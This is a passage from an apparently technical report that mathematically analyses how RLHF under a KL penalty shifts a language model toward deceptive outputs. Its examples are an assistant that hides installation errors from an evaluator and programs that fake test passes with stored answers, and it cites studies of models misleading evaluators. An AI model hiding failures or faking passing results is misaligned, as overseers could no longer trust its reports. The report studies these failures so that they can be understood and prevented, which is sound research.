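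With a suspicion of 0.9 and the chance of success back at 0.5, the observed return is 3.5 for open logging, 3.3 for hiding and −4.4 for stopping. The evaluator prefers open logging, but hiding is still far above the base model's average of −0.45. As the penalty weakens, hiding and open logging both become more likely and stopping becomes less likely. At β = 2, the assistant hides errors 1.8% of the time instead of 1%, and overestimation error and observed return have both risen.

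Hiding becomes less common relative to open logging at every β, but its total frequency can still increase because the base model's most common plan looks much worse than either. Hiding becomes rarer than in the base model only when β falls below about 0.28, where the small gap between 3.3 and 3.5 starts to matter. In this setting, a moderately strong penalty preserves some deception that a weak enough penalty would remove.

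### Compared with the truly best policy

The theorem's proof requires the trained policy to have a lower true return but a higher observed return than π*, the policy with the highest true return. A penalised optimum meets the first condition almost automatically, because at any finite β it gives some probability to every output the base model can produce, so it falls short of π* unless those outputs are all equally good.

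Only the condition on observed return can fail. J_obs rises continuously as β falls, so if π* has a higher observed return than the base model but a lower one than the best-looking output the base model can produce, π_β and π* have equal observed return at exactly one value of β. Below that value, Lemma D.2 applies, and π_β must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

In the main CUDA example, where suspicion is 0.5, π* is open logging, with an observed return of 3.5. Hiding looks better than this by 1, and stopping looks worse by 5.5. The penalised optimum therefore matches π* when hiding is 5.5 times as common as stopping. The ratio of their probabilities is

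(0.01/0.50) × exp(6.5/β),

where 6.5 is the gap between their observed returns. Setting this equal to 5.5 gives exp(6.5/β) = 275, so the threshold is

β = 6.5/ln 275 ≈ 1.16.

Open logging has no underestimation error for training to reduce, so the failure below the threshold must be deceptive inflation. At β = 0.5, for example, observed return is 3.63 and overestimation error is 0.197, compared with 3.5 and 0 for open logging.

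At β = 2, observed return is 3.20, so the theorem does not apply. The policy shows neither failure relative to π*, even though it hides errors three times as often as the base model. It does not meet the definition because it still stops 5.9% of the time, which lowers its observed return by more than the hidden errors raise it.

True return keeps rising as β falls slightly below the threshold, and peaks at about 3.47 near β = 0.9. In this range the assistant is still improving by the evaluator's own values, mainly because it stops less often, so the threshold does not mark the point where training starts to do harm either.

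The threshold, like any value of β, depends on the scale of the reward. It is 1.16 times k, so if the evaluator prefers a silent log to a visible failure by only 60 to 40, k is about 0.2 and the threshold is about 0.23. The threshold also depends on the base model. If the base model stopped only once in a thousand attempts and still hid errors once in a hundred, it would already look slightly better than pure open logging, so no threshold would exist and the theorem would apply under any finite penalty.

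Even the untrained base model can meet the definitions of both failures. When the chance of success is 10% and suspicion is 0.9, the best policy is to always stop, and no policy looks worse to the evaluator. The base model, which stops half the time, has a higher observed return than this policy, a lower true return, more overestimation and less underestimation. A comparison with π* alone therefore cannot show that optimising for approval caused a failure.

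Above the threshold, deceptive inflation relative to π* is impossible, because it requires a higher observed return than π* has. Overjustification is still possible. In the NumPy example with an evaluator who is 90% confident that silence means success, suppose the base model uses verbose logging 98% of the time, uses default logging 1% of the time and stops 1% of the time. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy stays close to this mixture. It looks worse to the evaluator than default logging, which is the best policy, but it still counts as overjustification because it has a lower true return and almost no underestimation error.

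### Compared with a fully informed evaluator

The remaining comparison changes only the evaluator, keeping the penalty and the base model fixed. Let ρ_β be the *informed optimum*, the policy that maximises true return minus the same penalty. This would be the optimum of RLHF's objective if the evaluator saw everything and were equally reliable. Any difference between π_β and ρ_β comes from the evaluator's mistakes.

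Write Ω(π) for the penalty. Since π_β is the best policy for observed return minus the penalty, it does at least as well there as ρ_β:

J_obs(π_β) − β Ω(π_β) ≥ J_obs(ρ_β) − β Ω(ρ_β).

Since ρ_β is the best policy for true return minus the penalty, it does at least as well there as π_β:

J(ρ_β) − β Ω(ρ_β) ≥ J(π_β) − β Ω(π_β).

Now add the two inequalities. Both penalty terms appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

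J_obs(π_β) − J(π_β) ≥ J_obs(ρ_β) − J(ρ_β).

Each side is a policy's net overestimation, so the penalised optimum has at least as much net overestimation as the informed optimum. The argument assumes only that Ω is the same in both objectives, so it works for any regulariser, including none. Economists often combine two optimality conditions in this way to show that a choice must move in the direction of a change in incentives.

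The inequality is strict if the two policies differ and at least one of them is the only optimum of its objective. Under the KL penalty, both are unique, so any difference between them means strictly higher net overestimation. Here too the gap has an exact size. In its own objective, each policy beats the other by β times a KL divergence, and adding these amounts gives

[J_obs(π_β) − J(π_β)] − [J_obs(ρ_β) − J(ρ_β)] = β [KL(π_β‖ρ_β) + KL(ρ_β‖π_β)].

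The equation for the base model is the special case in which every output has the same true return, so the informed optimum is π₀.

In the main CUDA example at β = 2, the informed optimum stops 22.3% of the time, logs openly 76.4% and hides errors 1.2%. The evaluator's mistakes raise hiding to 3.1%. Net overestimation is −0.65 at the informed optimum and −0.13 at the penalised one, and the difference of 0.52 matches the formula. Both values are negative, so the evaluator underrates both policies on average, and the higher value means that its average rating is closer to the truth.

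Surprisingly, the misinformed evaluator's policy has a higher true return than the informed optimum, 3.34 against 2.94. Open logging's true return is 2.5 higher than stopping's, but this evaluator estimates the gap at 5.5. The exaggerated gap pushes the policy further from the base model, in this case mostly in a good direction. The informed optimum still scores higher on true return minus the KL penalty, 2.61 against 2.39. At the weaker penalty of β = 0.5, the informed optimum also has the higher true return, 3.48 against 3.43.

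### When neither failure occurs

Lang and colleagues' theorem guarantees deceptive inflation or overjustification. Higher net overestimation does not, because net overestimation can rise without either definition being met.

Suppose the base model produces two outputs equally often, a good one worth 10 and a bad one worth 0. The evaluator recognises the good output, but on seeing the bad one wrongly gives 90% probability to its being the good one, so the bad output has an observed return of 9. The theorem allows any belief, and this one need not be absurd, because the bad output might leave the same log as some other output worth 10 that this base model never produces.

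At β = 1, the ratio of bad to good outputs is exp(9 − 10) = 1/e under this evaluator, and exp(0 − 10) under a fully informed one. The results are as follows:

| Policy | Bad output | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 5.00 | 9.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Penalised optimum | 27% | 7.31 | 9.73 | 2.42 | 0 |
| Informed optimum | 0.005% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The penalised optimum produces the bad output more than a quarter of the time, while the informed optimum almost never does. The penalised optimum has a much higher overestimation error than the informed one but a lower observed return, so this is not deceptive inflation. It has a lower true return but no lower underestimation error, so it is not overjustification either. The theorem's claim that one or the other must occur therefore fails here.

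The equation behind Lemma D.2 shows why this is possible. Higher net overestimation means that E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower, and also that J_obs is higher or J is lower. Deceptive inflation requires both higher E⁺ and higher J_obs, while overjustification requires both lower E⁻ and lower J. In this example, E⁺ is higher and J is lower, and neither definition covers that combination.

This evaluator prefers the good output, so it gives the policy no incentive to deceive. Training cuts the bad output from 50% to 27%, which lowers overestimation error and raises true return relative to the base model. But the bad output looks only 1 worse to the evaluator when it is actually 10 worse, so the feedback corrects it too weakly, and the penalty preserves much of the base model's behaviour. Without the penalty, even this slight preference would eliminate the bad output.

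The opposite mismatch, a lower E⁻ with a higher J_obs, can be harmless. If hiding is removed from the main CUDA example, the base model stops half the time and logs openly the other half. At β = 2, the penalised optimum stops 6% of the time and the informed optimum 22%. The penalised optimum has less underestimation and a higher observed return than the informed optimum. Again neither failure occurs, but here the evaluator's mistake raises the true return from 2.94 to 3.35.

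### Does the theorem extend to DPO?

DPO's target is the penalised optimum, so the comparisons above directly test the remark by Lang and colleagues that their result extends to it.

Their argument uses a more general method, inverse preference learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh (2023) introduced in *Inverse Preference Learning*. IPL also fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a Q-function, which gives the value of taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. For a fixed policy, the Q-function determines the reward, because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted average value of the next state. IPL puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the Q-function to people's choices, alternating this fit with steps that improve the policy.

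Hejna and Sadigh prove that if the underlying algorithm converges to the optimal policy for a given reward, IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons. The proof needs a regularisation term on the rewards so that the best fit is unique. With partial observations, the best-fitting return is G_obs, so Lang and colleagues conclude that IPL, and therefore DPO, inherits both failures.

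The conclusion depends on what "optimal" means in Hejna and Sadigh's theorem, which is whatever the underlying algorithm optimises. With an algorithm that has no penalty, IPL would aim for the policy that maximises J_obs, and Lang and colleagues' theorem would apply as stated. But to recover DPO, Hejna and Sadigh use an algorithm called XQL, which maximises reward minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy μ. Its optimum is

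π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp{[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/α},

where V* normalises the probabilities. When the policy takes only one action, a whole response, no next state remains to be valued and Q* is simply the reward. With μ = π₀ and α = β, this is π_β.

The part of Lang and colleagues' argument about the learned reward therefore carries over to DPO, but the theorem does not automatically do so. The theorem concerns a policy that maximises J_obs, whereas DPO aims for one that trades J_obs against distance from the base model. Relative to the truly best policy, DPO's target must show one of the failures if β is below the threshold, and may show neither if β is above it. If the three CUDA plans were three single responses with the same true and observed returns, DPO at β = 2 would target the policy that hides errors 3.1% of the time. That policy shows deceptive inflation relative to the base model, but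 neither failure relative to the truly best policy. As β goes to zero, DPO's target approaches a maximiser of J_obs among the responses the base model can produce, and the remark becomes accurate for those responses.

The connection is looser for agents that act in an unpredictable environment. DPO's implicit reward for a sequence is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base model. The chance of a successful installation is the same under both and cancels, so success and failure after the same plan have the same implicit reward. With errors hidden, the observed return is 11 for success and −2 for failure. DPO applied to whole sequences cannot fit both returns, so its policy may differ from the one in the table. IPL with XQL avoids this problem because it averages over the possible next states before it exponentiates.

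## How much probability moves to deceptive outputs

Training under the KL penalty produces deceptive inflation relative to the base model exactly when it raises overestimation error. The formula for π_β also gives how much training changes overestimation error and the frequency of any kind of output.

In the simplest case, every deceptive output earns δ more reward than every honest one. The penalised optimum then multiplies the odds of deception by exp(δ/β). When rewards vary within each group, the result depends on the highest rewards as well as the averages, and weakening the penalty can first reduce deception and then increase it. Shapira and colleagues published the identity behind these results. The bounds, worked numbers and remaining derivations below are original to this report unless a source is cited.

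### The covariance identity

Let g(y) be any bounded property of an output, such as its length, its overestimation error, or a 1 if it hides a failure and a 0 if it does not. Write E₀ for an average over the base model's outputs. Since π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the average of g at the penalised optimum is

E_β[g] = E₀[g exp(r/β)] / Z.

The normalising constant Z is itself an average over the base model, E₀[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting E₀[g] from both sides and putting everything over Z gives

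E_β[g] − E₀[g] = {E₀[g exp(r/β)] − E₀[g] E₀[exp(r/β)]} / Z.

The expression in braces is the definition of a covariance, so

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues in this report's notation, and it is exact at every β. Replacing exp(r/β) with 1 + r/β gives the earlier approximation for strong penalties.

With g as overestimation error and r as observed return, deceptive inflation relative to the base model occurs exactly when overestimation error has a positive covariance with exponentiated observed return across the base model's outputs. In the CUDA example, an output is a plan, and both quantities are averages over success and failure.

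### Two groups of outputs

Now suppose that g is 1 for deceptive outputs and 0 for all others, which we can call honest for short. Let p be the base model's probability of a deceptive output, and p_β the probability at the penalised optimum. Let m_D be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's deceptive outputs, and m_H the average over its honest ones. Then E₀[g exp(r/β)] = p m_D and Z = p m_D + (1 − p) m_H, so

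p_β = p m_D / [p m_D + (1 − p) m_H].

Subtracting p and simplifying gives Corollary 2 of Shapira and colleagues:

p_β − p = p(1 − p)(m_D − m_H) / Z.

Deception becomes more common exactly when m_D is larger than m_H. Shapira and colleagues add that a base model confident in its own knowledge has p(1 − p) close to zero, which "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". This is true if p is small enough, but how small it must be depends on β and the rewards. When deceptive outputs dominate Z, Z is roughly p m_D, and the small factor p cancels. In an example below, p(1 − p) is one in a million and the penalised optimum still produces deceptive outputs 99.8% of the time.

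Odds make the effect easier to see. Dividing p_β by 1 − p_β removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

log[p_β/(1 − p_β)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + log(m_D/m_H).

The new log-odds of deception are thus the base model's log-odds plus a term that depends on the rewards and β. This term already appears in a theorem by Shapira and colleagues about correcting the reward. The term multiplied by β is the smallest amount developers would have to subtract from the reward of every deceptive output to stop training from making deception more common.

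In the three-output example at β = 0.1, m_D is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, and m_H is 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91 because the garbled log adds almost nothing to it. The odds of hiding are therefore multiplied by m_D/m_H ≈ 63, which gives the 39% in the earlier table.

Using the average reward of each group would give the wrong answer here. The hidden failure's reward is 0.53 above the honest average, which would multiply the odds of hiding by exp(0.53/0.1), or about 200, and put the rate of hiding at 67%. Garbled logs lower the honest average, but a policy can avoid producing them without hiding failures.

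### A limit on the shift

Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards among the outputs that the base model can produce. Every value of exp(r/β) lies between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β), and so do the averages m_D and m_H. Therefore

|log(m_D/m_H)| ≤ (r_max − r_min)/β.

The log-odds of deception can move by at most the reward range divided by β. Calculating this bound does not require knowing which outputs are deceptive. The shift equals the bound when all deceptive outputs have the highest reward and all honest ones have the lowest.

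Rewards in the three-output example differ by at most log 6 ≈ 1.79. At β = 1, the odds of a deceptive output can therefore rise by a factor of at most 6, which would raise its probability from 1% to 5.7%. The probability actually rises to 1.6%. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, which is too loose to be useful.

### A constant reward gap

If every deceptive output has a reward exactly δ above every honest one, m_D/m_H is exp(δ/β), and the odds become

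p_β/(1 − p_β) = [p/(1 − p)] × exp(δ/β).

The optimal policy deceives half the time when these odds equal 1, which happens at

β = δ / ln[(1 − p)/p].

The CUDA example fits this case if the assistant always installs the drivers and always attempts CUDA, so that it only chooses between open logging and hiding errors. In the setting of Lang and colleagues, the gap between the two plans' observed returns is

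δ = (1 − w)[5 − h(5 + r)],

where w is the chance of success, h the evaluator's suspicion and r the deduction for hiding. The factor 1 − w appears because the plans differ only when the installation fails. With w = h = 0.5 and r = 1, δ is 1. The table assumes an evaluator reliability k of 1 and gives the rate of hiding for two base models.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Hides errors, from a base rate of 1% | Hides errors, from a base rate of one in a million |
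|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60.0% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The assistant hides errors half the time at β ≈ 0.22 for the first base model and β ≈ 0.072 for the second. The behaviour is 10,000 times rarer in the second model, but developers can weaken the penalty by only a factor of three before reaching this threshold, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the base odds.

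The change is also more abrupt when the behaviour is rarer in the base model. From a base rate of 1%, the rate of hiding errors rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.42 to 0.15. From a base rate of one in a million, the same rise happens as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062. A developer who tested the one-in-a-million model at β = 0.1 would find hidden errors in about one attempt in 45, and after halving β would find them in almost every attempt.

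With a KL penalty, the probability of hiding also depends on the size of its reward advantage. Without a penalty, RLHF selects hiding whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/6, however small that advantage is. With a penalty of β = 0.2 and a base rate of 1%, hiding occurs 99.8% of the time when suspicion is 10%, 60% when it is 50%, and 1.6% when it is 80%. The penalty therefore gives developers some benefit from evaluators who are fairly suspicious, even if their suspicion is below 5/6.

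### Why a small shift costs almost nothing

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes β as the price of moving away from the base model. With two plans, we can calculate this price directly. If the policy hides errors with probability x, its KL divergence from the base model is

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to x is the log-odds of x minus the log-odds of p. As probability moves to hiding, the KL penalty therefore grows at a rate of β times this difference, while expected reward grows at a rate of δ. The two rates are equal at the optimum, which gives the formula above again.

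At x = p, the marginal KL penalty is zero. However large β is, the first small increase in hiding gains reward with almost no penalty, so a positive reward gap always makes deception more common than in the base model. The marginal penalty rises as hiding becomes more common, which limits the increase.

Solving for β gives the penalty needed to keep deception at a chosen rate μ:

β = δ / {log[μ/(1 − μ)] − log[p/(1 − p)]}.

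If δ = 1 and the base rate is 1%, β must be at least 0.61 to keep hidden errors at or below 5%, and at least 1.42 to keep them at or below 2%. With the same δ and a base rate of one in a million, a β of 0.11 keeps them below 1%. A developer needs estimates of δ and p to use this formula, and both are hard to obtain for a behaviour that evaluators fail to notice.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) applies the same mathematics to answers that a program marks as valid or invalid, for instance by checking a mathematical result. The reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, so valid answers take the place of deceptive ones, with δ = 1. Dymetman proposes that developers choose a target rate of valid answers instead of a value of β, which is hard to interpret.

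That paper also shows why a trained model might differ from the exact optimum. With a constant gap, the exact optimum keeps the base model's relative frequencies within each group. A real network may be unable to represent this policy, so training has to produce a different one. Dymetman compares two such candidates in an example with five outputs, three of them valid. One gives valid outputs 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the base model. The other gives valid outputs 98% of the time, but produces the same output 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher. A weak penalty could therefore lead a real model to rely on a few deceptive outputs, even though the exact optimum would spread its deception over many.

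### Averages over prompts

The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, so the average result can't be calculated from the average base rate alone. Suppose two base models each hide errors in 1% of attempts overall. The first does so 1% of the time on every task, and the second does so 10% of the time on a tenth of its tasks and never on the rest. With δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the first model's rate rises to 60%, as above. The second model's rate rises to 94% on the tasks where it sometimes hid errors and stays at zero on the others, for an average of 9.4%. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues calculate the covariance separately for each prompt before averaging.

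### The gap in units of preference

Because Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds of preference, a constant gap δ corresponds to a fixed share q of evaluators' choices going to the deceptive output. The factor exp(δ/β) is then

[q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

For a 60–40 preference, this is 1.5 at β = 1 and 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 at β = 0.05. The table shows the resulting rates, starting from a base rate of 1%.

| Evaluators choose the deceptive output | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β at which half the outputs are deceptive |
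|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.009 |
| 55% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 35.9% | 0.044 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 97.1% | 0.088 |
| 80% | 3.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.302 |

At β = 0.1, the 60–40 preference gives 37% here, slightly below the 39% in the three-output example, because this example has no garbled logs for the policy to shift probability away from.

If the base model were equally likely to produce either output, the optimal policy under the penalty would produce the deceptive one 60% of the time at β = 1, as often as evaluators prefer it, and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. When reward is measured in log-odds, a penalty coefficient below 1 therefore makes the policy favour the preferred output more strongly than the evaluators do, apart from any bias it inherits from the base model.

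### Why the direction can reverse

When rewards vary within each group, a weaker penalty does not always mean more deception. Shapira and colleagues prove that as t = 1/β increases, the average of g changes at the rate Cov(g, r), where the covariance is now under π_β and not the base model. For two groups, this becomes

dp_β/dt = p_β(1 − p_β) × (average reward of deceptive outputs − average reward of honest outputs),

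with both averages also taken under π_β. At first, they are close to the base model's averages. But as the penalty weakens, the policy selects higher-reward outputs within each group. If a few deceptive outputs have very high rewards, the deceptive group's average can overtake the honest one's, even if it started lower.

Normally distributed rewards show how this works. Suppose the rewards in a group have mean μ and variance s² under the base model. Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) and completing the square in the exponent gives another normal density, with the same variance and mean μ + s²/β, times the constant exp[μ/β + s²/(2β²)]. This constant is the group's average exponentiated reward. Hence

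log(m_D/m_H) = (mean gap)/β + (variance gap)/(2β²),

where each gap is the deceptive group's value minus the honest group's.

As β falls, the variance term grows faster than the mean term, so a group with a lower average but more variable rewards eventually gains. Suppose the mean gap is −0.5 and the variance gap is 0.1. The two terms cancel at β = 0.1. From a base rate of 1%, the results are as follows:

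| β | log(m_D/m_H) | Deceptive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.64% |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.45% |
| 0.2 | −1.25 | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | 3.06 | 17.7% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 99.6% |

As β decreases, deception becomes rarer until β = 0.2, where the average rewards of the two groups under π_β are equal, and then becomes more common. A developer testing β = 1, 0.5 and 0.2 would see deception fall each time.

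The later rows depend heavily on rare outputs. If the variances are 0.2 and 0.1, the average reward of deceptive outputs at β = 0.1 is 4.5 standard deviations above its value in the base model. Only about four in a million of the base model's deceptive outputs have rewards that high. At β = 0.05, the average is nearly nine standard deviations above, and a real base model may have no such outputs. So even if rewards fit a normal distribution in ordinary samples, the estimate could be good at moderate β and poor at small β. For some distributions with heavier tails, the average exponentiated reward is infinite.

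In a counterexample from the appendix of Shapira and colleagues' paper, the effect reverses in the other direction. All undesirable outputs have reward 1. A small share η of the other outputs have a reward R greater than 1, and the rest have reward 0. If ηR is less than 1, the undesirable outputs have the higher average reward, so training with a strong penalty makes them more common than in the base model. As the penalty weakens, the outputs with reward R dominate, and undesirable outputs become rarer than in the base model.

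With η = 0.1 and R = 2, for example, as β decreases, the odds of an undesirable output rise to 1.67 times the base odds at β = 0.91, return to the base odds at β = 0.46 and then fall towards zero. Swapping the two groups is more worrying. Suppose honest outputs always have reward 1, while evaluators detect 90% of deceptive outputs, which have reward 0, and are fooled by the other 10%, which have reward 2. Training then makes deception rarer than in the base model if β is above 0.46, and more common if β is below 0.46. At β = 0.1, training raises a base rate of 1% to 96%.

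With a finite set of outputs and a weak enough penalty, the group containing the single highest-reward output receives most of the probability, whatever the groups' average rewards. If one group has the larger share of its outputs above every reward level, its average exponentiated reward is at least as high as the other group's at every β, so its probability never falls below its base rate. A higher average reward does not guarantee this.

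### Choosing the best of N samples

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-N sampling, the base model produces N outputs for a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's outputs with a reward no higher than that of y. If there are no ties, the system returns y when y is one of the N samples and the other N − 1 all have lower rewards. The probability of y is therefore

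N π₀(y) U(y)^(N−1).

The factor N U^(N−1) replaces exp(r/β)/Z. Since its average under the base model is 1, the same steps as before give

E_N[g] − E₀[g] = N Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)),

which is Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues. They point out that, unlike the formula for π_β, it describes the actual procedure exactly. A larger N puts more weight on the highest-ranked outputs, so deception can reverse direction here too.

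Best-of-N uses only the ranking of rewards, not their size. If every deceptive output ranks above every honest one, the system deceives whenever at least one of the N samples is deceptive. This has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single sample is deceptive. If p is 1%, the system deceives 15% of the time with 16 samples and 50% with 69. The result is the same whether evaluators prefer deception by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1, whereas under the KL penalty a 51–49 preference has little effect unless β is very small.

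However, under best-of-N, no output can become more than N times as likely as in the base model, whatever the rewards, because U is at most 1. With 100 samples, a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million can reach a rate of at most one in 10,000.

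## Outputs the evaluator cannot tell apart

In the examples so far, evaluators rewarded a deceptive output because it looked better than an honest one. A faked success can also look exactly like a real one. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers passes the same tests as a program that solves the problem, so an evaluator who sees only the test results has no reason to prefer either.

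When the evaluator cannot tell fakes from genuine passing programs, training under the KL penalty makes passing programs more common, but the share of them that are fakes stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. As a result, if an evaluator's beliefs are correct for the base model, they remain correct on average after training, and training cannot lower the true return. Both results can fail when outcomes depend on chance, as they often do for agents. The proofs and worked numbers below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

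### Why the mix stays the same

Let o be an output's *appearance*, meaning everything the evaluator sees of it. If the reward depends only on appearance, all outputs with appearance o have the same reward, R(o), and the formula for the penalised optimum becomes

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(o)/β) / Z.

Adding this up over all outputs with appearance o gives the probability of the appearance itself:

π_β(o) = π₀(o) exp(R(o)/β) / Z.

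Dividing the first equation by the second cancels everything that involves the reward:

π_β(y | o) = π₀(y | o).

Training changes how often each appearance occurs, but the mix of outputs behind it stays as it was in the base model.

One part of the KL divergence measures the change in how often outputs with a given appearance occur, and the other measures the change in the relative frequencies of outputs that look the same to the evaluator. Changing those relative frequencies increases the penalty but not the reward, so the optimal policy keeps them as they are in the reference policy.

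In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues prove the same result for pairs of outputs. If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same at the optimum as in the base model, at every β. In a small simulation, the more common of two equally rewarded answers remained 15 times as likely as the other. They also show that the ratio is preserved if the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the base model to the trained policy, although the formula for the optimum differs. They are concerned that preserving the ratio limits diversity. In mathematics, for example, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, so training never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. When evaluators can't distinguish real successes from fakes, the same property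 prevents rare fakes from becoming more likely relative to common real successes.

The Bayesian reading of the formula leads to the same result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. Two outputs that look alike to the evaluator have the same pseudo-likelihood, so their relative odds stay the same, just as they would for two hypotheses that make the evidence equally likely.

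### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a model writes a program for each of two tasks, and the evaluator sees only whether each program passes the tests. On the easy task, the base model solves the problem 57% of the time, fakes a solution 3% of the time and visibly fails the other 40%. On the hard task, the figures are 2%, 8% and 90%. Fakes are therefore 5% of passing programs on the easy task and 80% on the hard one.

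A real solution is worth 1, a visible failure 0 and a fake −1. The evaluator believes that on both tasks 5% of passing programs are fakes, so every pass has an observed return of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. As before, the evaluator's reliability k is 1.

| Task | β | Solves | Fakes | Visibly fails | Fakes as a share of passes | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Very large (base model) | 57.0% | 3.0% | 40.0% | 5% | 0.54 |
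| Easy | 0.5 | 85.6% | 4.5% | 9.9% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Easy | 0.2 | 94.3% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 5% | 0.89 |
| Easy | Towards 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Hard | Very large (base model) | 2.0% | 8.0% | 90.0% | 80% | −0.06 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 8.0% | 32.2% | 59.8% | 80% | −0.24 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 18.2% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Hard | Towards 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 80% | −0.60 |

As β goes to zero, the policy comes to produce only the best-looking outputs, and its rate of faking approaches the base model's rate among those outputs. Faking rises only from 3% to 5% on the easy task but from 8% to 80% on the hard task, although both tasks use the same evaluator, reward and penalty.

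Lang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this kind of tie, in which the truly best policy also has the highest possible observed return. Without a penalty, always faking would be as optimal as never faking. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the base model's mix of faked and genuine outputs.

Repeatedly sampling from the base model until a program passes the tests has the same effect as the limit of small β, because both leave the base model conditioned on passing. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this procedure on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add hidden tests to a less thorough original set. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and used the hidden tests to check the programs that had passed the original ones. Resampling can't reduce the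 share of wrong programs among those that pass, so that share sets a ceiling on accuracy. Weaker models had lower ceilings, because more of their passing programs were wrong. Several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling. Many of the wrong programs were probably mistakes rather than deliberate fakes, but the same calculation applies to both.

### An evaluator who is right about the base model

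On the hard task, true return fell because the evaluator thought 5% of passing programs were fakes, when 80% were. Suppose instead that the evaluator is right about the base model. Then, for every appearance o, the observed return R(o) is the average true return of the base model's outputs with that appearance.

The trained policy has the same mix behind each appearance, so R(o) is also the average true return of *its* outputs with that appearance. Averaging over appearances gives

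J(π_β) = Σ π_β(o) R(o) = J_obs(π_β).

Net overestimation is therefore zero at every β. Neither training under the penalty nor weakening it ever lowers observed return, so true return never falls either. In the CUDA example, by contrast, true return peaked near β = 0.9 and then declined.

On the hard task, 80% of passes are fake, so an evaluator who knows this values a pass at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and prefers a visible failure. At β = 0.5, training reduces the share of programs that pass from 10% to 3%. As β goes to zero, the policy always visibly fails, and true return rises from −0.06 to 0. But the real solutions disappear along with the fakes, because the evaluator can't reward one without rewarding the other.

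The evaluator is right only on average, and its errors on individual outputs can become more frequent. On the easy task, an evaluator who believes that 5% of passing programs are fakes is correct about the base model, but overestimates each fake by 1.9 and underestimates each real solution by 0.1. The overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ are both 0.057 in the base model. As β goes to zero, the share of programs that pass rises to 100%, and both errors rise to 0.095. Because overestimation error and observed return have both increased, this is deceptive inflation relative to the base model, even though the evaluator's average rating is correct and true return has risen from 0.54 to 0.90.

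Lang and colleagues prove a related result in their appendix (Proposition D.1). J_obs equals J when the evaluator knows which policy produced the observations, knows how the environment works and applies Bayes' rule correctly. This evaluator's beliefs are the correct probabilities given the observations, so averaging them over all the observations the policy produces gives the true distribution of what happened. The proof allows for both random observations and chance events in the environment.

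However, the evaluator in Proposition D.1 must know the policy being evaluated, and RLHF produces that policy only after training on the evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's beliefs would have to change as the policy changed. When the proportions among outputs that look the same to the evaluator stay fixed, the evaluator only needs to know the base model. Proposition D.1 then needs to hold only for the base model, because the fixed proportions extend it to every β.

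This knowledge is easier to obtain, because the base model exists before training starts. Developers could inspect a sample of its outputs in full, find out how many of its passing programs are fakes and tell the evaluators. Without such help, evaluators can be badly wrong. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to assess answers and programs. These people overestimated the models' performance. Lang and Forré also cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed the model had completed a checklist.

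### When chance decides the outcome

Both results require the policy to control the whole output. In the CUDA example, the assistant chooses a plan, but whether the installation works depends on chance.

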